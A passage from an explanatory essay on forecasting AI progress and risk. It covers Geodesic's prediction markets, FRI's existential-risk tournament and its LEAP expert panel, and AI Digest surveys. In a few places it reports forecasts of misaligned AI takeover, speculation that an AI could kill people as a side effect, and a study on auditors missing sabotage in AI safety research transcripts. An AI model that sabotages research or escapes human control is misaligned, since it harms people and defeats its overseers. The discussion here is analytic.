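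These outcomes are easy to check, but they measure how other people receive the research, and Geodesic's way of combining them could favour the wrong project. A user called BoltonBailey imagined one project with an 80% chance of producing a paper. If it did, the paper would have a 50% chance of conference acceptance and a 50% chance of ten citations. A second project had only a 20% chance of producing a paper, but that paper would be certain to achieve both. Averaging the three market prices scores the second project higher, at about 73% compared with 60%, even though the first is twice as likely to lead to an accepted paper (40% compared with 20%). Geodesic agreed that its rule would choose the second project but thought such cases unlikely, because it expected most small teams to be able to produce a paper in nine months.

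A LessWrong reader worried that using upvotes as a target would encourage people to game them. Geodesic replied that the students gained nothing extra from upvotes and that using several measures reduced the risk of gaming. Geodesic also decided not to choose any projects at random. Only chosen projects have outcomes, so even if all three do well, nobody will know whether the rejected ones would have done better. Research began on 1 December 2025, so papers were due in September 2026, and the citation markets can run for another year after that.

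### Predicting experimental results

Forecasts of an experiment's result can be scored against the data, without a judge's opinion. They could also be useful to alignment researchers, who can't run every experiment they think of.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested how well language models and human experts could predict which of two published research ideas had worked better. It used 1,585 test pairs. The experts worked in groups of five and spent more than 45 minutes on each prediction. In mid-2025, leading models without special training did no better than chance, but later models have done better on a related task.

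In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight data science competitions, such as one on identifying dog breeds. Half of the proposals were meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the existing program and its score, and the proposed change. The researchers ran the experiments and could compare 269 of the predictions with the results.

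The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and the worst, Kimi K3, 69%. Some of that success may have come from recognising which changes were meant to do harm. Predicting the size of the change was harder. The usual measure is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions that don't track the results at all. Opus 5.5 scored 0.49 and Kimi K3 only 0.13. Under a simple statistical model, someone who ran only the idea that Opus 5.5 ranked highest would get, on average, 70% (√0.49) of the gain available from the best idea. For Kimi K3 the figure is 36%.

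An accuracy of 70% would be very useful to a researcher with little computing time, but all five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. Its accuracy also varied between tasks, with an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds, so a good record on one kind of experiment is weak evidence of accuracy on another.

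Competition scores are very different from alignment questions, which are often about whether a model will do something nobody has seen it do before. The evidence on such questions is limited and less encouraging. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), both human researchers and ten leading AI models were poor at predicting the results of six AI safety experiments. A record of earlier experiments does seem to help, and it improved language models' predictions in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026). A team can build such a record quickly by running many variations on one experiment, but researchers starting a new alignment agenda don't have one yet.

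## What did the largest tournament on existential risk find about AI?

In 2021, Tetlock and Ezra Karger, now FRI's research director, applied for a grant to study existential risk. At the time, many people were citing estimates from a single book, *The Precipice*, in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within about a century at 10%. Tetlock and Karger wanted numbers from a large group of people who had all answered the same questions. Karger also hoped that experts and superforecasters would come closer to agreement if they discussed the risks together. FRI ran the resulting Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022.

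### How it worked

The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (A summary that FRI wrote with Rose Hadshar reverses these two numbers, although its own table lists 88 superforecasters.) To find experts, FRI contacted people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, nuclear, biological or climate risks, and asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts then used applicants' publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and a third settled disagreements. The tournament had more questions about AI than about the other topics, so FRI accepted more AI experts. About 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI risk.

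Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, FRI merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and everyone debated and revised again. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise their own once more. Over the four stages, participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasoning.

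Every participant forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions on subjects such as the cost of the largest AI training run. Matt Clancy, who used the results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), counts 59 questions in all and says people typically spent dozens of hours on them.

FRI set aside money to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, which asked participants to predict what superforecasters and experts would forecast. Teammates also voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. But the headline estimates for 2050 and 2100 are what participants said they themselves believed. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI attached no reward to those answers, so Hadshar's summary is misleading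 when it calls them "incentivized".

### The estimates

FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The medians for AI alone were lower. (The 6% and 1% sometimes quoted as final figures for extinction from AI are really the ones for all causes.)

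| Caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about eight times as high for 2100. Dividing each group's median estimate for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough probability that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction. For 2100, this is about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, so the two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity at all.

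Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice the chance they gave AI, but they thought it only about a fifth as likely as AI to cause extinction. Superforecasters and experts agreed almost exactly on natural risks such as asteroids, both giving about a 0.004% chance of extinction. Karger took this as evidence that experts don't give higher numbers for everything.

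However, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics. They may have believed that the world is fragile in general or that AI will make the other dangers worse, or they may just have been pessimistic. Karger said the data can't separate these explanations.

The groups disagreed less about what to do. When FRI asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

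### Why months of debate changed so little

Before any discussion, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, these figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start. All of the narrowing came from the experts, because the superforecasters' estimate also fell.

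Some of the apparent change in the experts' forecasts may have come from dropout rather than persuasion. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. For example, if five experts start at 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, and the two most worried leave, the median falls from 6% to 3% even though nobody has changed their mind. Karger doubted that those who left would have changed their forecasts much, but agreed that dropout was a big problem for measuring changes in belief.

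In the teams' written summaries, sceptics argued that it would be extraordinarily hard to kill all but 5,000 people. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about 10,000 belong to uncontacted tribes, and others saw no reason for an AI to hunt down people who posed no threat to it. More worried participants replied that an advanced AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of, or kill people as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Sceptics also cited decades of failed predictions about AI, while their opponents cited recent progress that had beaten expectations.

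The two groups were closer on what AI would be able to do. The median AI expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. But the groups seem to have disagreed widely about how such AI would affect the world. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

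A survey after the tournament supports this. Among the superforecasters who answered it, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%, and it rose to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was therefore still six times as high under that assumption, compared with about nine times without it. When the deadline for extinction was moved to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, so the experts' estimate was only a little over twice as high. Only about 20 AI experts answered, and the survey didn't define extinction, but the answers suggest that many superforecasters expected any disaster to come long after AGI.

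Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes an account of the debate by Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and after that the problem began to look solvable to them. But this person probably had other doubts that never came up.

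McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact was about how powerful it would become this century, even though the forecasts of AI's abilities were similar. His explanation was that two people can expect AI to get the same score on a mathematics test, but one may see that score as a sign of general intelligence and the other as skill at a narrow task.

He also thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly. They asked people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more, but he would have preferred to argue about a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Other participants complained about the format. One, who described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week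 for feedback, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Another had never had a really productive disagreement in a comment thread and kept wanting to set up a call.

Karger followed the discussions as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In one kind of exchange, an expert cited Ord's estimate, a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion went no further. Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. However, FRI later held a much longer debate about AI alone, and it didn't bring the two sides much closer either.

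*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the results, puts more of the blame on the participants. It suggests that they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when nobody would be able to prove them wrong for decades. It notes that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other people were. The difference between their near and distant forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects the danger to come from future systems would forecast in the same way. Their overestimate of other people's worry is better evidence, but it shows only that they misjudged their colleagues, and they could still be right about AI.

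### Did the experts know enough about AI?

McCluskey, who saw only a fraction of the participants, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met. Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI only from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He wrote that he would have been more inclined to defer to the tournament if its arguments had been better.

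Alexander did not think the forecasters were stupid, though. Both groups gave sensible and similar answers about risks with plenty of past data, such as natural pandemics and global warming, but they disagreed about things that had never happened before.

FRI concedes that its experts were a convenience sample, people who were available and willing to spend four months on the project. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement takes extinction from AI unusually seriously. But Karger thought the bias could also run the other way, because the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to take part. Three superforecasters turned down the invitation because they didn't think the risks were real, which may have made the remaining group slightly more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger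 was somewhat reassured that the experts' estimates were close to those in earlier surveys.

Choosing different experts could easily have changed the answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about a catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read them. So a panel of leading machine learning researchers might know far more about AI than FRI's experts did and still give a lower estimate of the risk.

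### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some of their forecasts were soon out of date. The superforecasters had expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million and the experts had expected $65 million, but by July 2023 a leak had already put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million.

To estimate how much the risk forecasts might have changed, Alexander looked at Metaculus. Between summer 2022 and July 2023, the chance of an AI catastrophe implied by its users' forecasts rose from 6% to 15%. If the superforecasters had raised their estimate in proportion, it would have gone from about 2% to 5%, still less than half the experts' 2022 estimate.

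FRI asked a few participants again in May 2023, and most didn't want to change their forecasts. Alexander wasn't surprised, because the main news since the tournament was that AI might arrive sooner, and most participants had already expected AGI by 2100. But these few answers can't show what the whole group would say after several more years of progress, so the XPT is best read as a record of opinion in 2022.

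### Effort and dropout

Some participants felt that others had barely engaged. One of them admitted doing less than they wanted because the work was so demanding. Karger answered that critics can say this about any study of busy experts, and that no earlier study of these risks had engaged them as much.

He also thought dropout mattered much less for the final estimates than for measuring persuasion, because the people who stayed hardly changed their minds. That is reasonable if the people who left had similar views, but one commenter doubted that they did. Experts who join a four-month tournament on existential risk may also be unusually open to strange ideas. FRI has since moved toward surveys, which take less time.

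### Were the best guessers more skilled?

The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave a median 0.088% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts by the same measure gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that top group had only five people.

If people who are better at predicting opinions are also better at predicting events, the true risk may be lower than either group's median. FRI considers this link plausible but says there isn't yet enough evidence to establish it for long-range forecasts. It also notes that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts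 with each other, so they may have known what the others would say.

People tend to assume that others think as they do, which might explain the numbers better than deliberate conformity, since people who had adopted the group's opinion would have ended up near 0.38%. In a mostly sceptical group, this tendency harms a worried forecaster's score much more than a sceptic's. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and assumes that everyone agrees misses the superforecasters' median by about 0.3 percentage points, while someone who does the same at 10% misses it by almost 10. The sceptic also comes closer to the experts' median of 3%. Sceptics could therefore get good scores without knowing more about AI. This explanation is consistent with Karger and colleagues' finding that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's concern.

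*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's later check on the tournament's short-range questions, found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Accuracy on these questions therefore hasn't settled the disagreement about existential risk so far.

### Percentages and odds

FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. FRI then showed the same people a list of events with known low probabilities, such as the roughly one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked again. Their median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

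It is hard to know which answer to believe. Many people have little sense of the difference between 2% and one in a million, so the list may have helped them say what they meant. But when FRI removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained, so they may have meant "very unlikely" rather than a particular number.

When Karger discussed this in 2024, FRI hadn't yet tried it on the tournament's participants. An FRI employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect could matter a lot. If the new wording lowered the experts' estimate by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% would become about one in 33,000.

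### Asking other good forecasters

In September 2022, while the XPT was running, Samotsvety (2022) published its own forecasts, partly at the request of the FTX Foundation. The group gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100 and an 81% chance of transformative AI by then. Both figures assumed that no other catastrophe came first.

A takeover needn't kill anyone, so the 25% isn't directly comparable with the XPT's figures, but the different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. For both the 25% and the superforecasters' 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe to be right, at most about one takeover in 12 could kill at least a tenth of humanity. Few people who worry about a takeover think mass death would be that unlikely if one happened.

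It is also unclear whether Samotsvety's forecasters are better than FRI's. A commenter on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* pointed out that Lifland alone had done about as well on Metaculus as the community aggregate, and expected the group's combined forecasts to do much better. Another commenter noticed that several of the strongest performers in Alexander's forecasting contests, including Samotsvety and Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that these were a handful of cases from overlapping communities. Samotsvety's members chose to work together, and several had a long-standing interest in AI risk. FRI had more forecasters and selected them for records that had little to do with AI.

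Anyone who uses these numbers therefore has to choose between the superforecasters' estimates and the experts'. When Clancy asked whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, the answer depended heavily on which estimates he used. Karger advises trying both and being uncertain about any conclusion that changes, while remembering that both groups could be wrong in the same direction. For example, suppose a safeguard would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, it would save an expected 3 million lives on the superforecasters' estimate and 24 million on the experts'. A government willing to pay for the safeguard if it saved at least one million expected lives would pay on either estimate, but if its threshold were ten million, its decision would depend on which group it believed.

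## How accurate have forecasters been about AI, and does that show whose risk estimates to trust?

We can learn little from the earliest crowd forecasts about AI. A Metaculus tournament on AI progress drew only about 25 to 35 forecasters per question and few useful comments. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest on another platform, Hypermind, to forecast how well AI models would score on several benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare them. A year later, models had beaten the forecasts on most of the benchmarks. Progress was slower than expected only on a test of robustness, which measures how well a model handles inputs altered to fool it. This was also the benchmark most relevant to safety, so some readers worried that capabilities were advancing faster than safety. A single benchmark is weak evidence for that, but forecasters underestimated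 capabilities again in the XPT.

### The XPT's first 38 answers

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, a count that seems to treat each deadline as a separate question. The 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score was about equal to the third percentile of participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about unlikely events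 that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median forecast on each question improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

The AI questions separated the groups more clearly. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
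|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.30 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.47 |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.16 |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.74 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off. Superforecasters gave these four results an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%.

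On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Specialists may expect their own field to advance faster than outsiders do, which would have helped the experts' scores on AI and hurt them on climate technology. So their AI scores may not mean that they understood AI especially well.

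Accuracy on these questions had no clear link with participants' estimates of existential risk, but this is a weak test of whose estimates to trust. If most questions are about slow trends and rare events, someone who has thought little about AI can do almost as well as someone who understands it very well.

### Seventeen to one

Someone who only wants to know about AI might ignore the hydrogen forecasts and look at which group did better on the AI questions. Bayes' rule offers a way to turn that into a number. Treat the two groups' forecasts as rival accounts of how AI develops. Then

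odds on the experts after the results = odds before × (experts' probability of the results / superforecasters' probability of the results)

If the three benchmark results were independent, we could multiply their ratios:

2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 ≈ 17

A reader who started undecided would now be about 94% confident in the experts' account. Including the olympiad would raise the ratio to about 65. If the reader also used the odds without the olympiad to weight the two groups' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 (3% and 0.38%), the combined estimate would rise from 1.7% to 2.9%.

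But the results aren't independent. Better language models raise scores on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and reading together, so anyone who saw one big jump would expect the others. Suppose AI progress is either fast or slow, and each benchmark result has an 80% chance of happening if it's fast and a 5% chance if it's slow. The experts give fast progress a 30% chance and the superforecasters give it 10%. The experts' probability for any single result is then 27.5%, and the superforecasters' is 12.5%, a ratio of 2.2. Multiplying three such ratios gives almost 11. But the experts' probability that all three results happen together is 15.4% and the superforecasters' is 5.1%, so the correct ratio is only about 3. Adding more benchmarks can't raise it above 3, because the results can only show that progress is fast, and the experts thought that three times as likely as the superforecasters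 did.

Nobody asked the XPT's participants how likely the results were to occur together, so we can't calculate the true ratio, but it is probably much closer to 3 than to 17. The comparison also leaves out the climate questions, where the superforecasters did better. There is a good reason to leave them out, but choosing questions after seeing the answers makes the ratio less trustworthy.

A larger problem is that the benchmarks measure how fast AI is improving. A superforecaster can admit being wrong about that and still think AI is unlikely to kill everyone. In the survey after the tournament, the experts' estimate of extinction risk was about nine times the superforecasters', and still six times when both groups assumed AGI by 2070. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, that assumption removed less than a fifth of the gap. Assuming that AGI would arrive in 2030 might remove more,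 but the survey didn't include that question.

The weighted estimate of 2.9% therefore gives the experts' forecasts too much weight. It rests on the assumption that a group that predicted test scores more accurately will also predict more accurately whether AI will escape human control and what it would do then.

The next big set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, since both groups expected it.

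### Forecasts for a single year

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast how AI would advance during 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the 421 respondents came mostly from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

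| Question for the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
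| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts were very good for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and too low for Cybench. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because of the scrutiny those scores would attract. The forecasters had some help on FrontierMath because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were typically too low, and those made after it were slightly too high.

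Forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The starting figure in the survey was partly based on data from August 2024. An up-to-date figure for the three companies' revenue would have been about $6.4 billion, and even a forecast that it would triple would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents who gave ranges were also too confident about revenue. Epoch AI found that the ranges people considered 80% likely to contain the true figure did so only 58% of the time for revenue, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

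The respondents also forecast how OpenAI would rate its models under its framework for assessing their risks. The median forecasts were a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same rise for models' ability to act autonomously, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three happened. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much, but respondents clearly found the ratings harder to predict than most of the benchmarks.

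Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. Lifland, for example, expected AGI in the early 2030s at the time, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away, partly because he doubts that benchmarks are a good guide to real-world ability.

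In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, points out that the median respondent was about right on benchmarks and expected human-level machines in 2030. It suggests that the world therefore seems to be on track for that date, but calls this inference naive. Respondents who expected such machines later were just as accurate, so their dates fit the evidence equally well.

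Several of the top forecasters are known for taking AI risk seriously. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third out of 413, and three AI Futures Project staff members came 10th, 16th and 41st. But those three had agreed to have their names published with their forecasts, and colleagues who did badly may have been less willing to be named. Lifland, who ran the survey and kept his own ranking anonymous, worried that people were reading too much into the leaderboard given how few questions there were.

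A 2026 survey covers similar topics, and AI Digest can score it after the end of December. Cotra forecast how long AI models' "time horizon" would be by the end of 2026. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, measures this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In January 2026, the best model could do software tasks that take a person about five hours, with a 50% success rate. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours. By February, she had written in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

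### When forecasters said in advance what a result would mean

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a study of whether language models could help someone cause an epidemic. In it, 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated when AI would match a team of expert virologists at solving practical laboratory problems, and how much more likely a large human-caused epidemic would be once it did. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but FRI reported that it had already done so in early 2025.

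This miss is more informative about danger than the XPT benchmark results, because the participants had said in advance how the result should change their risk estimates. They thought the risk of such an epidemic would be two to five times higher once AI reached this level, so anyone who stood by that forecast had to raise their estimate immediately. Nobody in the XPT had said what a high MATH score would imply about the risk of extinction.

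The multiplier itself is still untested. Large human-caused epidemics are rare, so many years could pass without one whether the risk had doubled or not changed. People who misjudged the date by more than five years might also have misjudged the danger, in either direction.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI began a larger and more regular study in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer a new set of questions roughly every month. The panel, known as LEAP, also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI industry workers, a much broader group than the XPT's AI experts.

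FRI scores probabilities with the Brier score. For quantities, panelists usually give three numbers: a median, a 25th percentile (which they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below) and a 75th percentile. If f is the forecast for percentile q and x is the outcome, the penalty is

q(x − f) if the outcome is higher than the forecast

(1 − q)(f − x) if it is lower

Suppose someone's 25th percentile for a benchmark score is 60. The penalty is 0.75 × 20 = 15 if the score turns out to be 40, and 0.25 × 20 = 5 if it turns out to be 80. Overestimating is penalized three times as much as underestimating by the same amount, so a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by giving a number that has a 25% chance of being too high.

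Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, or less than ten minutes per question. Lifland complained about similarly quick work on Metaculus, though these experts also wrote explanations averaging 92 words. FRI dropped the results of at least one question, about AI in schools, because panelists had read it in opposite ways.

The early forecasts varied widely, but economists, computer scientists, policy researchers and industry staff gave similar answers as groups. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly slower progress. About half of the total variation came from disagreement between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. Almost everyone expected slower progress than the leaders of the big AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

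### What did the 23% mean?

In the first survey, panelists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" one, AI is a capable assistant that rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In the "moderate" one, it is an effective collaborator and can do almost any freelance software job that would take a person up to five days. In the "rapid" one, it can match or surpass the best people at most things, from writing prize-winning novels to developing cancer cures. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would be closest to reality and a 28% chance that the slow one would.

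Critics pointed out that FRI had instead asked what percentage of LEAP's own panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. Suppose one forecaster is certain that 25% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another sees a 70% chance that 10% will choose it and a 30% chance that 60% will. Both should answer 25%, since the second forecaster's expected value is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%. But the first thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning a majority and the second gives it a 30% chance, so we can't tell from the answers alone which of these an expert believed.

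FRI accepted the criticism and rewrote the result as the average expert's prediction of how many panelists would choose each scenario. Critics also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious. It included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and no option described less progress. Murphy replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, so a world with less progress would still count as "slow". He also said that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

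That range of views is itself a problem, because people who disagree about what AI can do today will mean different things by "slow". Even so, AI has already gone beyond a large part of the slow scenario. The scenario assumes that scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from laboratories run by people, but AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### How the panel has changed its mind

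In spring 2026, FRI repeated one of its first questions, about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale runs from 5 (comparable to a leading brand of windscreen wiper) to 10 (comparable to the rise of humans), with electricity and cars at 8. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved in nine months because the superforecasters' average rose more. The public's average barely changed.

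In the same survey, FRI asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave even odds that it will happen by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. Combined with the 80% figure, this suggests that the experts see roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

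On a shorter-term question, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. They thought a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. So the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts of slower progress don't seem to reflect a fixed habit of expecting little change.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

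LEAP's panelists also predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026 at an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median forecast. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. At that rate, the best model would pass the superforecasters' 3.5 hours within about six weeks, with half the year left.

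The panel underestimated progress in mathematics by years. In 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, scored 87% on those tiers in 2026. That score is from a revised version of the benchmark, while LEAP's rules call for the original problems if the benchmark changes. However, the revisions are unlikely to explain a gap of more than four years.

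The most striking case is the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. In August and September 2025, the median expert in FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. About a year later, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

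Metaculus had a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which required an AI system to solve one of the problems independently and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035. Peer review of the Navier–Stokes proof may take a while, but the crowd had clearly expected the mathematics itself to take much longer.

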